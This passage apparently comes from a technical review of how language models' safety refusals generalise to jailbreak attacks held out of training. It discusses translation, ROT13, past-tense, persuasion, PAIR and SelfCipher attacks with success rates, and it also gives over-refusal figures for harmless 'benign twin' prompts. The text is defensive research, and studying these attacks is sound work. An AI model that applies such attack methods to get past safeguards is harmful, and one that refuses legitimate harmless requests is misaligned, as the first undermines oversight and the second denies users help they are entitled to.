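### Templates in 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) contains the widest test of held-out languages. Translating harmful requests in bulk is difficult because the models used to translate them often refuse. The researchers therefore had a model replace the harmful words in each request with labeled blanks, translate the resulting harmless template, and then fill in the blanks in the new language. They used harmful fillings to create attacks and harmless ones to create benign twins. A third kind of filling uses people, groups or events from the local culture.

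In their tests, refusals carried over unevenly between languages in current models. With one answer per prompt, translating a set of requests from English raised the attack success rate of Olmo 3.1 32B from 0% to 13.7%, but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B from 13.0% to 5.3%. Qwen 3.5 27B stayed below 1% with either version. The judge counted only unsafe answers, so Llama's lower rate could mean that it refuses better in other languages or that it understands and writes them less well.

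Neuwinger and colleagues used templates from 2,000 requests in 44 languages for training. They fine-tuned models on refusals and on helpful answers to matching benign requests, then trained them to prefer the better of their own answers. The test used different requests and added 16 languages absent from the safety training. The rates below are for translated requests. The last column averages the study's results for each held-out language.

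| Model | Attack success, 43 trained languages other than English | Attack success, 16 held-out languages | Benign twins refused, 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.0% → 6.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.3% → 14.1% |

Attack success in the held-out languages fell almost to the level of the trained ones. Apertus also refused benign twins less often, so over-refusal can't explain its gain, though it may explain a good part of Olmo's.

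Some held-out languages are easy tests, such as Bosnian, which is very close to Croatian and Serbian, both in the training data. Georgian is a harder test because it is unrelated to any of the trained languages. In Georgian, attack success fell from 13.7% to 1.3% for Apertus and from 21.3% to 2.2% for Llama, and neither model refused more benign twins than before. This is good evidence that the refusals did not depend on the words of the trained languages.

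The training helped much less in Zulu, even though it included Swahili, a related language. Apertus still gave unsafe answers to 9.7% of Zulu requests, down from 12.4%. As in the test on Qwen, the model's proficiency in a language seems to matter more than whether the training included a related one, although the study did not measure comprehension directly.

Lower attack success in a trained language can come with more refusals of benign requests. In Yoruba, which was in the training, attack success for Apertus fell from 26.7% to 1.2%, but its refusal of benign twins rose from 0% to 27.3%. For Llama, these refusals rose from 0% to 14.7%. Some of them may be justified, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels they checked. Still, the models seem to have partly learned to refuse anything in Yoruba that resembled the attacks.

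In Amharic, also a trained language, the success rate of attacks on Olmo rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. This may be because the training data taught Olmo to write better Amharic, which let it give harmful answers it couldn't give before. A comprehension check before and after training would show whether this happened.

The training also reduced general ability. Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus's fell from 63.3% to 51.4%.

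Holding out a language is still a test within one attack family, translation. Robustness to translation does not necessarily extend to other families. For example, the released model Apertus v1.5 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.8% of the culturally adapted requests, but to 24.6% when Neuwinger and colleagues put requests of that kind inside common jailbreak templates.

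## Training a model to refuse against training it to reason from written rules

A model trained on short refusals learns what to answer but not why, so developers have also tried to teach models the reasons. They hope that a model that recalls a written rule and thinks about what the user wants will also refuse requests in forms that did not appear in its training. If a request for help with fraud arrives in an unfamiliar code, such a model could decode it, recall the rule against fraud, and refuse. If this hypothesis is right, attack success rates on held-out families should be low, as long as the model can read the requests.

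### How deliberative alignment works

The best-known version is deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train o1, o3 and its other o-series models to refuse. These are reasoning models, meaning that they write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
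2. With the relevant part of the policy in view, a reasoning model writes traces that refer to it, and then answers. A grader model that can also see the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on these examples without the policy, so the model has to learn what the policy contains as well as how to apply it.
4. During reinforcement learning, the same grader scores the model's new answers against the policy.

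Earlier methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also start from written rules. But they use the rules only to produce the training signal, so the model never learns the text itself.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a simple code that replaces each letter with another. The user asks for a payment method that the police can't trace. In its written reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, finds the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. The hypothesis predicts this behavior, but a single chosen example can't show how often o1 reasons this way, or whether its safety training already included requests in ROT13.

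OpenAI also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but in the announcement it gives no success rates for them and doesn't explain what the training left out. In its main results, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it refused fewer harmless requests, so over-refusal doesn't explain its advantage. But these models, all from 2024, differ in much more than their safety training.

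Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* adds that people had essentially designed the test jailbreaks against models without this training. New attacks aimed at o1's reasoning could do better. Even the past-tense attack, which is older and simple, succeeded on 78% of requests for o1-preview within 20 attempts.

### The same requests with and without reasoning

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang and colleagues provide the controlled comparison that OpenAI's announcement lacks. They trained two copies of each Llama 3.1 base model on the same 5,000 direct harmful requests, teaching one to refuse and the other to reason first and then refuse. The models taught only to refuse gave harmful answers to about half of past-tense requests.

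GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, given each harmful request and guidelines on how to think about it. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal. The researchers removed the guidelines before training, much as OpenAI removes its policy, but they did no reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's policy specifies how the model should respond to each category of request, such as fraud. Wang and colleagues' guidelines are general advice. For the main models, the paper describes them as reasoning patterns, such as breaking the problem into steps and considering it from several angles. Some of these models' results are identical to those of a version that scored the safety of its own steps, so they probably did so too.

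The table gives attack success rates. All rows except the last allow one answer per prompt. In the last row, the attacker gets up to 60 prompts per request.

| Attack | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| SelfCipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
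| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Reasoning lowered every success rate in the table, including those of the five disguised attacks, which neither copy had seen in training. The average success rate of the four single-attempt attacks other than direct requests fell from 61% to 16% for the smaller model and from 69% to 15% for the larger one. The three other base models tested, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, also improved greatly against templates and SelfCipher.

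However, persuasion still worked on 44% of requests for the smaller model, while direct requests never did, so the model had not learned to recognize harm equally well in every form. The attacks are also less varied than they look. SelfCipher uses role play and examples of harmful answers to convince the model that the conversation is in cipher, but it doesn't depend on a real code. None of the attacks tests whether the reasoning carries over to text that the model must decode or translate.

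Training on more plain refusals sometimes made a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues increased the harmful training requests from 800 to 5,000, direct requests to the refusal-trained 8B model succeeded 3.5% of the time, down from 7.5%, but jailbreak templates succeeded 45.5% of the time, up from 31.5%. For models trained to reason, the larger training set lowered the success rate of every attack at both model sizes. The larger set also contained twelve times as many harmless examples, which may have made the refusal-trained models more willing to follow the instructions in a template.

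The paper explains these failures with an informal bound from earlier research on how classifiers cope with new kinds of data:

error on test attacks ≤ error on training requests + distance between the two inside the model + a remainder that training can't remove

Short refusals are so easy to learn that the model can reach low training error by relying on superficial features of direct requests. It may then represent disguised requests quite differently from direct ones. In plots of the models' activations, the refusal-trained model mixed disguised attacks with harmless requests, while the reasoning-trained model placed most of them closer to direct harmful requests.

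### Whether the rules add anything to the reasoning

The improvement in the table could come from reasoning in general rather than reasoning about rules. Wang and colleagues tested a longer set of guidelines that adds ten considerations, including the user's intent, historical context and the law. With GPT-4o as the writer, the longer guidelines lowered the success rate of past-tense requests from 17% to 12% and of persuasion from 44% to 30%, with one answer per prompt.

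The considerations made a bigger difference when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote the training examples:

| Training of the 8B model | Direct request | Past tense | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 3.5% | 50% | 92% |
| DeepSeek reasoning, short guidelines | 18% | 64% | 80% |
| DeepSeek reasoning, longer guidelines | 2% | 34% | 42% |

On two of these three tests, the model trained to reason from the short guidelines did worse than the one trained only to refuse. So reasoning alone isn't enough, and what it covers matters. But the longer guidelines also allowed 15 reasoning steps instead of six, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

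A change made at test time gives clearer evidence that wording matters. The researchers noticed that most successful PAIR attacks used an imaginary role or scenario, so they added a sentence before each request telling the model to pay attention to safety even in virtual situations. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B reasoning model and from 58% to 4% for the 70B one. Among the refusal-trained models, it stayed at 96% for the 8B model and fell from 94% to 84% for the 70B one. The reasoning models were much better at applying a new instruction. However, PAIR was no longer a held-out attack in this test, because the researchers wrote the sentence after seeing how PAIR's attacks worked.

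Models can also become more robust without any written reasoning. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with earlier safety training, persuasion succeeded on 26% of requests after reasoning training. It succeeded on only 4% after circuit breakers and 2% after latent adversarial training, two methods that act on the model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training led to more over-refusal than reasoning training, scoring 80% compared with 92% on a test of harmless prompts that look harmful. Circuit breakers scored 99%, but their training had included that test.

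All of these results share a weakness because Llama Guard 3, the classifier that evaluated the attacks, also selected the refusals for the reasoning training. The models may therefore have learned to produce the kind of answer that this classifier accepts.

### What the best of many answers can show

Wang and colleagues argue that refusal-trained models already know enough to refuse disguised requests, but don't reliably use that knowledge. Their evidence comes from best-of-N sampling, in which they drew N answers to each attack prompt, at a setting that makes answers fairly random, and counted the attack as failed if at least one answer was safe. This reverses the usual count, in which an attack succeeds if any of several answers is harmful.

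More samples can lower this success rate by luck alone. If each answer has the same independent chance p of being harmful, then

chance that all N answers are harmful = p^N

A model that answers harmfully 95% of the time is unsafe, but it has about a 96% chance of giving at least one safe answer in 64 tries.

The table gives the results for the refusal-trained 8B model. The last column shows the calculated result for eight answers if every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, equal to the rate in the first column.

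| Attack | One answer | All 8 answers harmful | All 64 answers harmful | All 8 harmful, if every request were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| SelfCipher | 58% | 34% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Past tense | 50% | 32% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 64% | 32% | 51% |

The comparison is rough because the single answers came from a setting that always picks the most likely next token. But the measured rates mostly fall far more slowly than the calculation predicts, so the requests must differ widely in how often the model refuses them. For a fifth of the past-tense requests, all 64 of the model's answers were harmful. If the model has the knowledge to refuse those requests, sampling didn't reveal it.

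For the other requests, the model gave a safe answer at least once, but this doesn't show that it recognized the harm. The judge may label an answer safe because it is vague, garbled or off topic, and random sampling produces more such answers. Even a real refusal could be one the model produces occasionally, whatever the request.

Testing harmless questions in the same disguise would help show whether a model's safe answers come from knowledge or chance. A tester would draw 64 answers to these questions and compare the refusal rate with the rate for harmful ones. If the model refuses the harmful questions far more often, it is distinguishing between the two kinds. If the rates are about equal, its safe answers are accidental. A second control would be a copy of the model fine-tuned only on harmless requests, to measure how many safe answers appear without any refusal training. Wang and colleagues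 report neither control, so their sampling results show that the models are inconsistent but not that they have hidden knowledge about safety.

The success of the reasoning training is better evidence that the models already had such knowledge, since it used the same 5,000 direct requests and produced far more robust models. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the models may have learned something new from it instead of drawing on what they knew. The poor results with DeepSeek's reasoning and the short guidelines suggest the teacher matters.

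### Students that learned to reason but kept unsafe habits

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, examined the teacher's role directly. They used seven open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters as teachers and six smaller chat models as students. Each teacher received the relevant safety policy and generated reasoning and answers. They then filtered these examples and trained the students on them without the policy, as in deliberative alignment.

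WildJailbreak, one of the three test sets, contains 2,000 prompts. The table gives attack success rates on it for five students and three of the teachers, with one answer per prompt.

| Student | Before | Taught by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Taught by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Taught by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
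| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 51.1% | 26.4% | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.8% | 20.0% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 35.4% | 22.2% | 17.8% | 9.8% |

Most students became safer, but two barely improved or got slightly worse with some teachers. Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts, but they didn't consistently produce safer students. The smallest teacher reduced students' general ability the most. The test prompts weren't in the training data, but the split was by prompt rather than by attack family, so the results are only limited evidence about new families.

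The PAIR attack, which rewrote each request in up to eight rounds, provides better evidence. After training, its success rate fell from 88% to 68% against Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% against Qwen 2.5 7B. The same kind of training therefore gave Qwen substantial protection but Llama rather little.

Many of the unsafe answers still contained the kind of reasoning the students had learned from their teachers. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers per prompt and found that, in a significant fraction of the failures, more than half of the answers were safe, so the students usually answered those prompts safely. This count is stricter than Wang and colleagues' because one lucky answer can't change the outcome. If each answer had a 90% chance of being harmful, at least one of eight would be safe 57% of the time, but more than half would be safe less than 0.1% of the time.

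To find out where the failures came from, the researchers compared each student with its own version from before the reasoning training. They fed the same prompt and answer to both and measured how similar the activations were at the last token:

similarity = (h_after · h_before) ÷ (‖h_after‖ × ‖h_before‖)

Here h_before and h_after are the lists of the model's activations before and after the new training. The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe answers, which suggests that the training had changed the model less in those cases. The researchers concluded that the unsafe behavior came from the original model and remained after the training.

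They then used the measure to choose the least similar of the eight answers. When they used the same layer in every model, this lowered the average attack success rate by 28% on one test set, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on the third, relative to the rate for a single answer. Choosing one of the eight at random changed the rate by less than 3%, so the gain came from the selection rather than from drawing more answers. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, selection still lowered the rates by 22% to 48%, so that stage had not removed the problem.

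The similarity results fit the idea that unsafe habits survive training, but they don't prove it. Safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse, so we would expect it to change refusals most. The measure might therefore only detect whether an answer is a refusal, regardless of where the unsafe answers come from. Choosing the least similar answer also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 8% and on general knowledge by about 11%, and the researchers did not test whether it increased over-refusal. A more direct test would be to give the same reasoning training to student models with different unsafe habits and check whether each keeps its own.

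### Whether the reasoning causes the refusal

A model that cites a rule and then refuses may not have refused because of the rule. It might have refused anyway and produced the reasoning because its training rewarded such reasoning. Wang and colleagues' experiments include a case where a model's reasoning didn't match its answer. One version of their model scored the safety of its own reasoning steps. On a jailbreak prompt, it gave a step the lowest possible score, 0.0, and then wrote the harmful answer.

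The researchers fixed many such failures by training the model to check its scores before answering and base its answer on them. With one answer per prompt, the success rate of jailbreak templates fell from 11% to 4.5%. So a model can express the right judgment without acting on it, and training can make it act on that judgment more often.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much the reasoning trace matters in four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five traces, and then five answers from each trace. Answers to the same prompt varied much less within one trace than across all five, which suggests that the models had not settled on a response before reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, fixing the trace made the outcome almost certain. On a scale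 from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003.

This shows that the trace influences the answer, but not that the model reasons its way to a decision. A complete trace often ends by stating whether to refuse, and the answer may depend only on that statement. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore cut some traces off after each sentence and let the model continue. They chose prompts where different traces had led to opposite outcomes. GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome gradually, but a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often did so after the first sentence.

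Two openings with almost the same meaning could have opposite effects on the distilled model. Compliance averaged 0.98 when the first sentence treated a question about identity theft as something the model itself was trying to figure out, but was 0.00 when it described the question as coming from someone else. The harm was identical, so the difference came from the phrasing rather than from a judgment about the request.

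More recent results suggest that much of the decision comes before any visible reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether four reasoning models would refuse. The probes used only the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace and were 76% to 88% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only that token's text did little better than guessing, so the information came from the model's processing of the prompt.

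This result has an innocent explanation, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, because some requests are so plainly harmful that no deliberation is needed. They therefore also tested whether later reasoning could change the outcome. They kept the first part of a trace, sampled eight final responses from it, and calculated

variation = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of responses that refused. The value is 1 if half refuse and 0 if all eight agree. With only the first 20% of the trace fixed, the average was already below 0.2. When the text of a trace seemed to change its mind about whether to refuse, the outcome was already nearly certain in about 74% of cases. Turning reasoning off altogether left the usual response unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when reasoning was on.

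Both studies included GPT-OSS-20B. Their results are compatible because Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for prompts where the reasoning trace changed the outcome, while Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set where it usually didn't. Reasoning may therefore matter most for unclear requests, which could include those disguised in unfamiliar ways. This is a guess, since neither study separated its results by attack family.

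Research on other tasks also gives reasons to doubt reasoning traces. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *RFEval* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can reward correct final answers even when the reasoning is incoherent. Deliberative alignment also ends with reinforcement learning, although its grader is given the policy.

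Robustness to several attacks also doesn't show what caused the refusals. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tries to stop reasoning models from learning superficial shortcuts in safety training. Its reinforcement learning version resisted 97.7% of GCG, PAIR and TAP attacks on average, compared with 92.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper argues that the three attacks share no surface features, and concludes that the model evaluates harmful intent instead of relying on such features. But PAIR and TAP are closely related, and none of the three systematically encodes or translates the request. A model could resist all three and still depend on features that encoding the request would hide.

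A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model to reason from policies that are identical except that one forbids help with picking locks. The training examples for that rule would all be in plain English. The tester would choose codes and languages that the safety training left out, check that both copies can read them, and then use them to ask about picking locks. If the rule causes the refusals, only the copy with the ban should refuse, and it should do so in the new forms almost as often as in plain English. Training two more copies on refusals without reasoning, with only one copy taught to refuse requests about picking locks, would show how much of this transfer depends on the reasoning.

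## How refusal fades with distance from the training prompts

Some held-out attacks resemble the training examples much more than others. In the test of 16 held-out languages, for example, Bosnian resembled them much more than Georgian did. A split by attack family ignores these differences and gives a yes-or-no answer about transfer, because every family is either in the training data or out of it. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance as a distance and plotted how often models refuse attacks at each distance. They also developed a theory of what happens when one person keeps testing a model with new attacks and another keeps patching it.

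### Measuring how far an attack is from training

Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned three open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to refuse the same 47 jailbreak prompts. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, which they also used for testing. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built the dataset by gathering jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations and having language models work two to seven of them into each harmful request.

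The fine-tuning was light. It kept the models' original parameters fixed and trained a very small set of added ones, using a method called LoRA at its lowest setting, rank 1. Training used 1,600 examples in all, counting repeats, so each prompt came up about 34 times.

For the test, each model answered 2,999 other WildJailbreak prompts ten times, both before and after the fine-tuning. Another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, judged whether each answer refused, complied or was ambiguous. The researchers dropped the ambiguous answers and calculated the share of refusals among the rest.

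To measure distance, they turned each prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, taken from the model's activations before the fine-tuning. They report results for three kinds of embedding. The first is the final layer's activation at the last token, and the second is the average of that layer's activations over all tokens. The third, called the spectral embedding, averages the layers and then finds the single direction that best summarizes the activations of all the tokens. If e(x) is the embedding of test prompt x, its distance from the training data is

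z(x) = the smallest value of ‖e(x) − e(t)‖ over the 47 training prompts t

The researchers then rescaled z separately for each model, so that the nearest test prompt has a distance of 0 and the farthest a distance of 1. A distance of 0.3 for Llama is therefore not the same as 0.3 for Qwen.

The researchers picked 2,615 of the test prompts for being close to the 47 training prompts by at least one measure, and only 384 at random. The average refusal rate over the whole test therefore mostly reflects how often the model refused prompts close to the training prompts.

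### The size of the effect

Wang and colleagues fitted several simple curves to the refusal rates after fine-tuning. For the spectral embedding, the best-fitting curve for every model was flat near the training prompts, then sloped in a straight line, then was flat again farther away. The table gives the results.

| Model | Average refusal before | Average refusal after | Refusal near the training prompts | Refusal far from them | Distances where refusal falls |
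|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% | 0.20 to 0.37 |

For Llama and Qwen, refusal rates on distant prompts are slightly below the average before fine-tuning, as we would expect if the training provided only coverage. But Mistral refused 57% of distant prompts, compared with an average of 12.1% before fine-tuning, so much of what it learned seems to have carried over. The claim in the paper's summary that fine-tuning "induces only local generalization" is too strong for Mistral.

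The other two embeddings also weaken that conclusion. With the last-token embedding, refusal rates far from the training prompts were 49% for Llama, 68% for Mistral and 46% for Qwen. With the averaged embedding, they were 52%, 58% and 44%. All six are well above the models' average refusal rates before fine-tuning. The paper's main figure uses the spectral embedding, which showed the strongest effect.

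The evidence that refusal falls with distance is good, though the finding is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Refusal was almost certainly lower at the far end in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, training setting and embedding. But the statistical model treats the ten answers to each prompt as independent, and a language model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. In the worst case, ten answers provide no more information than one, and the evidence is a tenth as strong as it looks. The score for how much better a curve fits than a flat line would still be in the hundreds for the spectral embedding. For Mistral with the averaged embedding, the score was only 6.7 even before this correction, so that result could be due to chance.

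Part of the slope may also predate the fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the curve to the refusal rate after fine-tuning, not to the increase in that rate, so if a model already refused prompts close to the training data more often than distant ones, the curve would exaggerate the effect of distance. This matters more for Llama and Qwen, which refused nearly 30% of the prompts before fine-tuning, than for Mistral.

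A curve is more informative than the single number that a random split produces. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which used a random split, fine-tuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with jailbreak prompts from 46% to 7%. A curve would show whether the remaining 7% was spread evenly over the test prompts or concentrated in those least like the training data.

A prompt may be far from the training data in an embedding because it uses an unfamiliar trick or because it asks about a different crime, and the distance doesn't show which. The same process also produced all of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks, so the same tactics can appear in training and testing. The curve therefore shows how far refusal extends within one collection of attacks, but not how a model would handle a held-out family such as ciphers. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer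 to a test by category. It reports that a model trained to refuse some kinds of unfinished harmful text became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

The experiment has other limitations. The models are small, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also chose amounts of training at which the effect was already large. Qwen's average refusal rate had risen by no more than two percentage points after 800 examples, but by about 45 after 1,600. One judge assigned all the labels, and the researchers excluded 282 of the 2,999 prompts from Qwen's main results because the judge's verdicts were ambiguous. If prompts far from the training prompts produce more ambiguous answers, excluding those prompts could change the curve.

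### What the checks on ability and over-refusal miss

At the main training setting, accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions changed by at most two percentage points. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, changed by less than 5%. No model refused more than one of 30 harmless prompts. These results show that training did not break the models or make them refuse nearly everything.

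One refusal in 30 harmless prompts doesn't rule out over-refusal near the training prompts, since the true rate could be as high as about 15%. More importantly, the harmless prompts were plainly worded, while the training prompts were all harmful requests in elaborate jailbreak form. A model could learn to refuse that form regardless of what the prompt asks for.

*WildTeaming at Scale* describes a Llama 2 7B model trained on general instructions and refusals of harmful jailbreaks. The model refused 7.2% of plain harmless prompts with alarming words, slightly fewer than a version trained without refusals. But it refused 54.8% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, compared with 0.8% for the other version. Adding harmless jailbreak-form prompts with helpful answers to the training data cut this rate to 2.8% and barely weakened the model's refusal of harmful jailbreaks.

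WildJailbreak contains 78,706 of these benign twins for training and another 250 for testing. Plotting refusal of benign twins against distance would show how much of the refusal in each curve comes from recognizing harm. If refusal of harmful prompts falls from 96% to 57% while refusal of benign twins stays near zero, the model tells the two apart at every distance, though less reliably far away. If both curves start near 96%, the model has learned to refuse everything close to its training prompts.

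Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, ran this kind of test on a different sort of repair, which changes a model's activations while it runs but not its parameters. They started from harmful prompts that a model had answered. For each one, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbors, five that kept the harmful prompt's structure and five that reused its key words.

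One method raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the harmful prompts and their variants from 31.2% to 81.5%. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.07 percentage points, but its refusal rate on neighboring harmless prompts rose from 2.9% to 29.2%. Another method did much better on a small Qwen model, where the refusal rate rose from 40.1% to 92.5% on harmful prompts and only from 1.4% to 5.8% on neighboring harmless ones. A method can therefore make a model refuse many more harmful prompts with a fairly small increase in refusals of harmless ones, but a general knowledge test doesn't measure that increase.

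### A game between an evaluator and a trainer

In the theoretical part of *The Evaluation Game*, a sharp edge replaces the gradual slope. Each training prompt makes the model refuse every attack closer than a fixed distance ε, and has no effect beyond that. If D is the set of training prompts, the attacks that the model refuses are

coverage(D) = all prompts whose distance to at least one prompt in D is less than ε

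We can picture the region where a model refuses as a ball of radius ε around each training prompt. The measured curves have no sharp cutoff, so ε depends on the refusal rate we require. According to the fitted spectral curves, Llama refuses at least 90% of the time out to a distance of about 0.10, and at least half the time out to about 0.32. Mistral's refusal rate drops below 90% at about 0.18 but never falls to half. Qwen's is below 90% even right next to the training prompts.

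The game has two players and proceeds in rounds. An evaluator sends a batch of attack prompts, and the result is the

miss ratio = (prompts in the batch outside the coverage) ÷ (all prompts in the batch)

The trainer then adds the batch and some variants of its own to the training data, and retrains the model before the next round. The evaluator wins by keeping the miss ratio above an agreed level for an agreed number of rounds. The trainer sees every prompt the evaluator sends, but the evaluator can't see how the trainer responds.

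Each player creates new prompts only by applying a set of transformations to existing ones. The theory assumes that these transformations form a mathematical group, which means that applying two in a row gives another transformation in the set, and that each one can be undone. For example, adding an instruction to answer in a particular format can be undone by removing the instruction.

Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on seven models by measuring how rewording a prompt moves its embedding. Multiplying the original embedding by a number and adding a fixed shift accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the new position. The shift that undid a rewording pointed almost exactly opposite to the original shift, as expected.

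However, these results come from the models' first layer. The distance experiment also used the last-token embedding from the final layer. With that embedding, shifts that should have been opposite were sometimes closer to parallel in two of the three fine-tuned models, Llama and Qwen. ROT13 should restore the text when applied twice, but it behaved that way in only about half the dimensions the researchers examined. The assumption is therefore a rough approximation whose accuracy depends on the embedding.

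### Five prompts on a circle

In the simplest version of the game, all the prompts lie on a circle with circumference 1. The evaluator has p evenly spaced prompts and sends them in order, one per round. The trainer can shift any prompt it has by a multiple of 1/q.

Take p = 5 and q = 3. In fifteenths of the circle, the evaluator's prompts are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the trainer can shift a prompt by 5 or 10. Shifting 0 by 5 gives a prompt at 5, which is one fifteenth away from the evaluator's prompt at 6. No shift of an evaluator's prompt lands exactly on a different one, so one fifteenth is the closest the trainer can get. In general, the smallest gap above zero between a shifted prompt and one of the evaluator's is

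critical ε = gcd(p, q) ÷ (p × q)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For 5 and 3 it is 1/15, or about 0.067.

If ε is no larger than this, the trainer's own variants are never close enough to cover a prompt that the evaluator might send. The trainer has to add all five prompts one by one as it receives them, so the miss ratio is 1 for five rounds and drops to 0 when the evaluator starts again from the first prompt.

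If ε is 0.08, slightly above the critical value, a prompt one fifteenth away is close enough. The trainer can then finish after three misses:

| Round | Evaluator's prompt (in fifteenths) | Miss ratio | Prompts the trainer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3, and shifted copies at 10 and 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | None needed |

Shifting 0 and 3 by 10 produces the copies at 10 and 13. These cover the prompts at 9 and 12 before the evaluator has sent either one.

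The model looks safe even sooner if the trainer instead shifts the prompt at 0 by 5 in the first round and makes no other variants. By round 2 the trainer has prompts at 0, 3 and 5, and the one at 5 covers the evaluator's next prompt, at 6. The evaluator records a miss ratio of zero, although its prompts at 9 and 12 would still get through. A perfect result in one round can therefore mean only that the trainer's variant happened to cover the next prompt.

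When ε is above 2/15, the first prompt and its two shifted copies cover all five prompts, so a trainer that may add both copies at once needs to see only one of the five.

The outcome also depends on whether the trainer can produce the same variants as the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator has 100 prompts and the trainer can shift by any multiple of 1/100. After seeing one prompt, the trainer can generate the other 99 exactly, however small ε is. If the trainer can only shift by multiples of 1/99 and ε is at most 1/9,900, it has to collect all 100 prompts from the evaluator. In practice, this suggests that an evaluator learns more from attacks the developer can't easily generate.

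Real prompts don't lie on a circle, and a real evaluator doesn't have to send them in a predictable order. The game also has no penalty for refusing harmless requests, so a trainer could win by making the model refuse everything. The theory shows how coverage could spread under its assumptions, but it can't be used to predict how many rounds of testing a real model needs.

### Why a fixed public test cannot confirm a repair

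Suppose a developer trains a model on a public set of 500 attack prompts, and the model then refuses all 500. It would get that score whether its robustness generalizes or covers only those prompts, so the score isn't evidence for either. This is why Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed test can't distinguish "a genuine fix from a memorized patch".

The argument applies to tests that the developer has seen and can train on, not to the first use of a fixed test that the developer has never seen. Even a test with new requests may be too close to the training data to show more than coverage. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their past-tense repair only on other past-tense requests.

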